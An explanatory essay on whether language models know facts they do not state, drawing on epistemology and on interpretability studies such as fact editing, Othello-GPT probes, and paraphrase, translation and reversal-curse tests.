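# What It Means for a Learned System to Know Something It Does Not State

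## Knowing that something is so, and saying it

People who build or use artificial intelligence often say that a system knows some fact, and sometimes that it knows a fact it never states. Most such claims concern language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. The claims are hard to assess because a language model stores numbers rather than statements that someone could read. Evidence about what it knows has to come from its answers, its other behaviour, or the numbers themselves, and these sources can conflict. Most of the terms used to analyse such claims come from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, though philosophers developed them with people in mind.

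### Knowing that

The verb "know" covers several things. Susan may know Alyssa or Vancouver, which philosophers call acquaintance. Ahmed may know how to ride a bicycle, which is a skill. Susan may also know a truth, such as that Alyssa is a musician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), last revised in January 2026, calls this propositional knowledge and sets out to explain it. Knowing who, what or whether is also propositional, since someone who knows who won an election knows, of some candidate, that this candidate won. Likewise, if a model knows what Australia's capital is, then it knows that Canberra is the capital. The claim that a model knows how to write a sonnet has no such obvious translation, although some philosophers argue that skill is also knowledge of propositions.

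On the best-known account, the JTB analysis (for "justified true belief"), a subject S has knowledge of P exactly when three conditions hold together:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P; and
3. S's belief in P is justified.

Textbooks often present this as the traditional view, but it was mainly its twentieth-century critics who spelled it out. Nearly all epistemologists now think a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge, because a justified belief can be true by luck, as in the cases Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Most still accept each condition as necessary, so the list is a good checklist.

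The truth condition makes "know" what linguists call a factive verb, meaning that "S knows that P" can be true only if P is true. Nobody knows that 84 is prime, for example, because it isn't. Allan Hazlett has disputed that "know" is factive, noting that people say after a miraculous comeback that the crowd "knew" the home team would lose, but most epistemologists regard that as exaggeration. Anyone who says that a model knows P is therefore also claiming that P is true, whereas someone who says that it believes P is not. An engineer who reports that a model knows Sydney to be Australia's capital is wrong about Australia, whatever is going on in the model.

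The belief condition requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to finding one answer likely. Colin Radford attacked it in 1966 with the story of Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing. Albert correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. His opponents reply that Albert has a belief he does not recognise, or that somebody so unsure does not know. The same dispute arises for models, where a good record of right answers may be the only evidence.

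The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he still did not know that it would. A believer can meet the condition without having argued for the belief. Most people would not know how to defend the belief that five plus five equals ten, but they still know that it does. Philosophers disagree over whether the justification must be internal to the believer, as evidence is, or can come from the reliability of the process that produced the belief.

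"Know" may also have a weaker everyday sense that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, the number of students who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons.

### Sentences, utterances and propositions

The letter P in these formulas stands for a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. An English speaker who says "Snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" use different sentences to express the same proposition. Likewise, two people can both believe that the earth is round without sharing a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), truth and falsity belong primarily to propositions, and a sentence is true or false only because of the proposition it expresses.

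One sentence can also express different propositions. "It's raining" is about Perth when somebody says it in Perth and about Oslo when somebody says it in Oslo, and "I ski" is about whoever is speaking. The philosopher P. F. Strawson therefore distinguished the sentence, the use of a sentence (with words like "I" and "here" given their reference) and the utterance, which is a single event of speaking or writing. According to the lecture notes *Strawson & Donnellan on Referring & Denoting*, he held that the use is true or false and the sentence itself is neither. For a language model, an utterance is one printing of some words in one run. If a model prints "It is the capital", the proposition depends on which city the user has just named, but software that only compares strings will treat all such answers as the same.

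Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) cites David Lewis's suspicion that the notion is "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata", because philosophers expect one kind of thing to meet so many requirements. Claims about models mostly rely on two of those requirements: a proposition has to be true or false, and it has to stay the same when the wording changes.

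### What a language model contains

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so an answer twenty tokens long takes twenty rounds.

The model turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives using other numbers, called weights, and large models have billions of these. In training, developers start with random weights, run text through the model, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over a huge amount of text, then make similar adjustments in later stages to favour the kinds of answer they want. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while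 the model is in use.

The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are a different matter. At each layer, and at each position in the text, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last hidden state yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

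where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take an invented case with only three tokens. After the words "The capital of Australia is", let "Sydney" score 3, "Canberra" 2 and "Melbourne" 0. The probabilities come out at about 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O, and retrieves it when somebody asks what water is made of. A language model's file of weights has no such entry, and the same weights help process questions about chemistry and about cricket. The model's hidden states are computed during a run and are specific to its input. Its probabilities are for tokens, given the text so far, so a figure of 26% for "Canberra" does not measure the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. The same question in French, or with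 one more word, may produce a different figure. Models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, but even then the file contains only weights that regenerate the passage when given the right opening. The sentences a model has to work with are those in its input and those it has already written, including any reasoning it writes before answering.

A learned system that stores no sentences may still contain something true or false. A map has no sentences in it, but it can be wrong about which side of a mountain a river is on.

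Philosophers' distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief also fits this machinery fairly well. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds while it is inactive, as someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. An occurrent belief is a judgment that is active at a given moment. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. On his account, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes, and the activations, the numbers that make up hidden states, would encode occurrent ones. This mapping gives researchers a place to look for each kind of attitude, but it doesn't settle whether anything found there deserves the name "belief". Chalmers partly sidesteps that question by using a looser category, "generalized propositional attitudes",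 which is wide enough to include a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

### Four ways of being unstated

"The model knows it but does not state it" can mean at least four things.

- The model never outputs the proposition. The human parallel is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong and keeps quiet. Any claim of this sort is relative to the questions somebody has tried, since a proposition missing from a thousand answers may turn up in the next one.
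- No internal item stands for it. In an example that Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor both discussed, a chess program follows a large number of specific strategies, and as a result it almost always tries to get its queen out early. Nothing in the program amounts to the instruction "get the queen out early".
- No training text said it. The sum 245 + 382 = 627 may be missing from every document in a model's training data, and the model may still get it right. Only a search of the data could establish this, and outsiders can rarely make one.
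- It only follows from other things the model has. People who think that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and it is implausible that each of these has its own entry in memory. On one proposal, a person believes whatever can be derived swiftly from what is stored. Swiftness comes in degrees, so the proposal leaves no sharp edge between what somebody believes and what somebody could merely work out.

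Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for another. A model may never state a fact that appears on ten thousand web pages, yet it can give on request a sum that appears on none. Neither the chess program nor the person counting planets has an internal item that stands for the relevant proposition, but the person has a stored premise from which it quickly follows, while the program has no such premise for the point about the queen. To find out whether an internal item exists, researchers have to look at the hidden states, for instance with a probe, which is a small classifier they train to predict some property from those states.

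### Sydney and Canberra

A language model might regularly answer "Sydney" when users ask for the capital of Australia, but correctly route the trip to Canberra when they ask it to plan a visit to the country's parliament. Does it know that Canberra is the capital?

The proposition is unstated in the sense that the model does not output it. The itinerary contains the word "Canberra" but does not identify the city as the capital. Whether the model outputs the proposition depends partly on how the software chooses tokens. With the scores invented above, a program that always takes the most probable token will print "Sydney" every time, while one that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will print "Canberra" in about a quarter of its answers. The proposition is almost certainly not unstated in the sense concerning training text, because ordinary web pages state it repeatedly.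 Neither habit shows whether an internal item represents the proposition.

The remaining possibility is that the proposition only follows from other things the model has. The itinerary relies on the parliament being in Canberra. Inferring that Canberra is the capital requires a further premise, that a country's parliament sits in its capital, and this is not true everywhere. The Dutch parliament sits in The Hague, but the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. The model could therefore have the location of one building right and have nothing right about capitals.

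The truth condition of JTB is met, since Canberra is the capital. The model could at most believe, not know, that Sydney is. Justification matters only if the model believes that Canberra is the capital, so the main question is whether it does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as states that typically make people act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. By that standard, the itinerary is some evidence that the model has the belief. But beliefs also typically lead to assertion when conditions favour sincerity, so the answer "Sydney" is evidence against it. By Hawthorne's way of counting students, the model would not know.

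People can be divided in a similar way. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Ben, who reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben realises at once that he needs another route, but he drives towards the bridge anyway the next morning, and again the day after. Schwitzgebel holds that it is not quite right either to say or to deny that Ben believes the bridge is closed. On this view, belief is a cluster of dispositions, and Ben has only some of them. Schwitzgebel also suggests that knowledge may be something like a capacity and belief something like a tendency, in which case Ben can know that the bridge is closed without fully believing it. Most philosophers would resist that, since it gives up the condition that knowing something requires believing it.

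The model's case is the reverse of Ben's, since its action is right and its words are wrong. The parallel is imperfect because Ben sincerely judges that the bridge is closed whenever he thinks about it, and it is unclear what in a language model would correspond to a sincere judgment. The model might answer "Sydney" only because that word so often appears near "Australia" in text. Testing it on more trips would help. Foreign embassies and the High Court are also in Canberra, and a user could ask for a trip to each. If the model plans those trips to Sydney, its answer about the parliament trip probably reflected only a fact about one building. If it plans them all to Canberra and still answers "Sydney" to the direct question, it is harder to treat that one answer as showing everything the model has learned about the capital.

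## How a state with no sentence in it can be true or false

Philosophers have three main answers to the question of what a proposition is, and the right answer partly determines whether the numbers in a language model can be wrong in the way that a map can.

### What each account requires of a knower

Bertrand Russell took a proposition to be a structure whose parts are the things it is about. The proposition that Canberra is a capital has two parts, the city and the property of being a capital. To know it, a system must have some connection to the city, perhaps through a chain of uses of its name that leads back to the place. How the system thinks of the city does not change the proposition. Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so "Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" express the same proposition. A model that affirms one sentence and denies the other therefore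 accepts and rejects the same proposition.

Followers of Gottlob Frege hold that propositions are made of concepts, or ways of thinking of things, whereas Russell held that they contain the things themselves. The Twain and Clemens sentences then express different propositions, and a model can know one without knowing the other. This view describes the model's behaviour better, but it requires more internal structure. The model needs the right concepts and a way of arranging them, since "Sydney is bigger than Canberra" and "Canberra is bigger than Sydney" use the same concepts.

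David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker identified a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. If a state leaves open only the worlds in a set S, it carries the proposition P when P is true in every world in S (S ⊆ P), and it is accurate when the actual world is in S. The state can meet both conditions without having parts that match the parts of a sentence.

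A map can be true or false without containing a sentence, because it rules out some possible worlds. If it shows a river east of a mountain, it rules out every world in which the river runs to the west. On the concept account, "the river is east of the mountain" and "the mountain is west of the river" are different propositions because they combine different concepts, and the map has no mark for "east of" or "west of" to settle which one it carries. On the possible-worlds account, both descriptions pick out the same set of worlds, so there is no need to choose between them. A list of numbers can be true or false in the same way, provided that something fixes which worlds each list leaves open.

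This leniency causes a problem in mathematics. The sum 245 + 382 = 627 is true in every possible world, as is every other mathematical truth, so on this account they are all the same proposition. Carrying that proposition doesn't require ruling anything out, so even a brick carries it. The account works best for matters that could have been otherwise, such as where a river runs.

### Attitudes without sentences

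Chalmers starts from the concept account but does not require it. In his generalized propositional attitudes, the attitude need not be ordinary belief or desire, and its object need not have the structure of a sentence. He counts a mouse with a map-like representation of places, or a bee sensing its surroundings, as endorsing a content, which a theorist can specify as a set of worlds or a spatial structure.

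The category is wide, but it excludes much of what researchers find inside models. Researchers may know which concepts are active in a system without knowing what proposition it represents. If *kill* and *humans* are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since it may represent that lenders often refuse people from some group either as a belief or as a goal. Chalmers calls the work of finding both the proposition and the attitude "propositional interpretability". The long-term aim he proposes is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgment, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. No log could be complete, because whatever believes *p* arguably also believes *p*-or-*q*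 for every *q*.

According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives a state its content appeal to information, to use, or to both. On an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of training. On a use principle, its content depends on what it causes. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms up, and the bending switches off the heating, so both principles favour the same content, that the room is warm. But a state that represented whatever happened to accompany it could never be wrong, so a theory has to pick out some conditions, or some use, as the standard. Given such a standard, if somebody holds a match under the thermostat in a cold room, it falsely represents the room as warm.

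### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) distinguishes three ways a system can carry information. Information is explicit only if the system has a physical item that stands for it, in a place where the item can affect what the system does, and a mechanism that reads such items. It is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, as Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms. It is tacit if the system merely works in a way that respects it. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, whose circuits produce the right answers without a list of sums or axioms from which to derive them. He thought every system needs some tacit know-how, because if it had to consult an explicit rule to read each explicit item, it would need another rule to read that rule, and so on.

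David Kirsh, in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), objected to thinking of explicit information as like words on a page. He thought explicitness depends on whether the system can use the information at once, in a time that does not grow with the size of the problem. In binary, 84 is 1010100. The last digit shows immediately that the number is even, but working out whether it is divisible by seven takes more steps. The same digits therefore make one fact explicit and leave another implicit, and which facts are explicit depends on what the reader can do.

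Kirsh's test needs adjusting for language models. A model runs each token through the same number of layers, so everything it computes in one pass takes a roughly fixed time. A more useful test is how much computation it takes to extract the information from a hidden state. Information is easiest to extract when a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is enough, because every later layer computes such sums anyway.

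### Is any part of a network the belief that *p*?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some networks have no part that is the belief that *p*. Everyday talk about belief, they wrote, assumes propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs have contents, cause actions and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay much the same. On this view, we can also ask which belief caused a particular action. Alice may have two good reasons for going to her office, to see her assistant and to read her email, but on a particular day go for only one.

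Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to sort sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur, into true and false. Each proposition was encoded as ones and zeros across sixteen input units, which fed four hidden units and then a single output unit. A high output meant "true". Every answer depended on weights throughout the network, so no weight stored only the proposition about dogs. They then trained another network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, that fish have eggs. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no part of the difference corresponded to the extra proposition. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an answer in such a network, and that if human memory works this way, nobody has beliefs as common sense conceives them.

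Ramsey and colleagues rejected the obvious reply that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives a question. They answered that such patterns come and go, so they are occurrent beliefs at most, and the argument concerns dispositional ones. Their comparison of two networks is less persuasive, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after training on the same list.

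Fact editing is a harder test of the argument. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for individual facts in GPT-J, an early large language model. They gave it "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted its hidden states until it no longer output "Paris", and then restored the original hidden states a few at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought "Paris" back. They then changed the weights in one such layer so that the model output "Rome". As Chalmers notes, the edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

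A simplified version of the edit shows why it can be so specific. Suppose that part of a layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers *k*, which the model computes for "Eiffel Tower", by a matrix of weights *W*. To make the result *v*\*, the list that leads to "Rome", an engineer can replace *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Then *W*′*k* = *v*\*. For another incoming list *j*, the output changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*j* / *k*ᵀ*k*. This change is zero if *j* is at right angles to *k*, and large if *j* resembles *k*. Meng and colleagues used a refinement that disturbs other associations less.

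The edit changes one association and leaves most others nearly unchanged, as functional discreteness requires, even though it generally alters every number in the matrix. So a piece of information can have discrete effects without having weights of its own. Ramsey and colleagues relied heavily on the absence of such weights in their argument.

This does not make the edited association a belief. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places that tracing identified, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model had stored the fact. Chalmers adds that the edits seem to work in only one direction. For example, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edits also seem to affect words more than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who came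 to believe that the tower was in Rome would not have these limits.

Researchers at Anthropic have also found localized features in hidden states. They re-expressed the hidden states of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet as 34 million units, with only a few active at a time. One unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude mention the bridge constantly. Chalmers reports that just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude did the interpreting. Most of these units look like concepts, and they occur in hidden states rather than weights, so they bear only indirectly on the 1990 argument.

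### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge needs a strict definition, or every regularity in a system's behaviour will count as something it knows. For example, Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen round the board, but it described only a habit.

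The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stricter test in 1990, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. Her example is a network that answers questions about tourist sights in Paris and Berlin. Davies's test has three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs have meanings, so an observer can group them by what they are about. All the questions about where the Eiffel Tower is form one group.
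- **Causal systematicity.** One mechanism inside the network accounts for all the answers in a group. A network that had memorised each question separately could give the same answers and fail this condition.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs in a group share a physical property that engages the common mechanism. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

We can distinguish a systematic network from one that has memorised its answers by intervening on it. Changing a mechanism shared by all its answers about the Eiffel Tower changes every one of them, whereas changing one memorised link changes the answer to only one question. If the chess program's early queen moves come from separate strategies, the program lacks causal systematicity and only conforms to the rule about the queen.

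Davies thought that networks with distributed representations lack syntactic structure because the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns share no property that could engage the same mechanism both times. Budding replies that the property need not be identical. Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to make the model process similar inputs in similar ways. For causal systematicity, she relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues, whose edits carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

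Part of Davies's objection is even weaker than Budding suggests. A language model starts with the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs, and the surrounding words affect only later layers. Two questions that both contain "Eiffel Tower" therefore share identical embeddings for that name at the start. Paraphrases without the name are harder to account for. Similarity is a weak condition for them, because "Paris" and "Berlin" also have similar embeddings, and a model must distinguish the two cities to be useful for travel. Budding's case therefore depends mostly on the editing results, which are open to doubt and which she calls preliminary. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge, since a system may be able to use it only for a narrow range of tasks.

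### A network that learned Othello

In the board game Othello, researchers know exactly which facts a system could get right or wrong. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of past moves does not directly give the current state of the board.

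*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network with the architecture of a language model, trained on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Each game was a string of squares, such as E3 or D6, and the network had to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible openings, the retrained network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

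They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of computation got the error down to 1.7%.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its hidden states until the probe decoded a different board, for instance one with a disc turned from white to black. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the alteration and 2.68 without it. The alteration also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

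After such an alteration, the network's state is false. The board has 3⁶⁴ possible arrangements, ignoring whether play could produce them, and "E6 is black" is true in a third of them. The altered state leaves open only arrangements with a black disc on E6, but in the actual game that disc is white. Information and use both support this reading, since the hidden states match the board in ordinary games and affect which moves the network predicts.

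The board does not explain everything the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that from about move 30, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the full board right. Altering the board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it may have a shortcut for endgames alongside the main method.

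### Black or white, mine or yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues took the same trained network and changed only the labels, using linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the best accuracy they reported at any layer. Always guessing the most common state for each square and move number would score 61.8%.

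| Labels | Kind of probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% |

The rules of Othello explain why the network might work this way. Othello-GPT predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a move's legality depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. With the labels "mine" and "yours", one rule covers both players. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the network's components attend only to every other move, which is consistent with these labels.

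Simple algebra explains why a linear probe fails on the black-and-white labels. Suppose that weighted sums of the hidden state give *m*, which is +1 if a disc is the mover's and −1 if it is the opponent's, and *t*, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product *mt*. A linear probe can combine *m* and *t* only into a score of the form *am* + *bt* + *d*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases (*m* = *t* = 1 and *m* = *t* = −1) add up to 2*d*, so *d* would have to be positive. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2*d*, so *d* would have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore get all four cases right, but a probe with one extra layer can compute the product.

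Later work mostly supports the mine-or-yours result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained models including versions of GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 on the game, and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board's layout. In the preprint *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Garg tested how much of the board a classifier could get right without working out any captures. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, a classifier given only who had placed each disc and when scored 80%. A linear probe of the network scored only 74%, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks captures. With the mine-or-yours labels, the classifier scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, and Garg calculates that the probe recovered 92% of the available improvement.

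The network might represent that E6 is black, or that E6 holds a disc of the player about to move. On the possible-worlds account, the choice hardly matters, because once the turn is fixed the two propositions are true of exactly the same boards. On the concept account, they are different propositions, and the evidence supports the second. By the adjusted version of Kirsh's test, the second is close to explicit, while the disc's colour is implicit because it follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

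The concept account also requires the parts of a proposition to recur in other propositions. "E6 is mine" and "D3 is mine" should have something in common, and a separate probe for each square cannot show whether they do. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts and, as its title indicates, reports structure that the separate directions share.

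Even the label "mine" goes beyond the evidence, since the network predicts moves for both players and has no side of its own. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and they imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, while someone thinking of Newton's law of gravitation, which uses the squared distance, would call it linear. People usually look for their own concepts in a model, whether or not its states divide things up the same way.

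## One proposition, many sentences

Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can say so whether the question is "What is Australia's capital?" or "Which city is the capital of Australia?" If a language model knows propositions, its answers should stay the same when the wording changes. Researchers test this by rewording a question, translating it or asking it in reverse. They also ask about things that follow from the answer, but this test is more contentious because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

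### Paraphrase

In a paraphrase test, a model answers several wordings of one question, and researchers count how often the answer changes. The wordings need checking because a careless paraphrase can change the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and ran two automatic checks for changes in meaning. They also turned off random sampling, so any difference between answers came from the wording, not chance.

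They tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025. The table shows some of their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A grader marked each answer right, wrong or not attempted, and the last column shows how many questions had marks that differed between wordings.

| Model | Benchmark | Right on original wording | Right by majority across wordings | Conflicting marks |
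|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 37.8% | 47.4% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed when the questions were reworded, yet almost 30% of the questions received conflicting grades. The model lost some correct answers and gained others, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Not all such conflicts bear on knowledge. The smaller Qwen model answers about 1% of SimpleQA correctly, so its conflicts are presumably mostly between a wrong answer and no answer.

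Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one wording as a sign of latent knowledge, which in some cases credited a model with knowing the answers to another 30% of the questions. But more wordings also give a model more chances to guess right. If a model guesses on yes-or-no questions, with an independent 50% chance of being right on each of five wordings, it will be right at least once on 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the questions and right every time on 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answer is a name or a date.

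Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They count a model as knowing that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club only if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two asking for the club and two for the band. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In 104 comparisons between wording close to Wikipedia's and more natural wording, they found no significant difference. This is compatible with the instability in the table because they compared overall performance, which barely changed in the other study either.

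A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact.

### Translation

A translation test asks the same question in two languages. The obvious measure is how often the answers agree, but a model that makes the same mistakes in both languages agrees with itself perfectly. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore looks only at claims that the model judges correctly in English:

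consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English).

The claims are all either true or false, so a model that guessed in the other language would still score about 50%.

Scores of this kind also rise when a model merely becomes more reliable. Suppose that a model gets each question right equally often in both languages, a fraction *s* of the time, and that *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Nothing gets lost in translation, but the share of right answers that survive it is only

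∫*s*² d*s* / ∫*s* d*s* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

because on many questions the model is hit-and-miss in either language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, correct for this. They ask each question ten times per language and fit a line *t* = *ms*, where *s* is the fraction of right answers in the original language and *t* the fraction in translation. A slope *m* of 1 means parity.

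The correction can change how two models compare. One of their benchmarks, ECLeKTic, consists of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. On its translated questions, the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models scored 25.4% and the smaller 18.0%, but the slope was about 0.82 for both. The larger model had more facts and carried over about the same proportion of them. Across 20 models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, Bajpai and colleagues found clear progress over time, and the gap between languages has nearly closed on their tests of mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning.

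Factual recall is still uneven across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. Training for consistency helps only partly. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages and found that the gains from the method that most improved consistency did not carry over to free-form answers.

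A model that passes may have learned the same fact twice, once in each language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and trained a model on English text and then on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned a subject of those facts. The model then had to pick the right answer in Persian from five similar candidates. A large majority of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts about Persian people and places, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred. The model had only 572 million parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

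A model that fails to state a fact may still have it. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, told models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to reason in, and translate the answer back. Accuracy on ECLeKTic rose by 15 points, compared with 6 points when the models reasoned in the language of the question. The information was in the weights, but the models often failed to retrieve it in the question's language.

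People can fail a translation test too. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined Pierre, who grows up in France and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and comes to accept "London is not pretty", without realising that London is the city he calls "Londres". Kripke thought there was no satisfactory answer to whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. On the concept account of propositions, Pierre has two ways of thinking of one city. A model that connects "Princeton" with Einstein's English name but not his Persian one may be in a similar position.

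### Reversed order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model was right 50.0% of the time in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt.

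They found a milder version of the problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders of the names GPT-4 saw in training, and the company may have trained it to avoid disclosing personal details.

Reversing a sentence doesn't always preserve the proposition, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" implies that he is her child, but not that he is her son, because it doesn't specify his sex. The invented facts avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit exactly one person.

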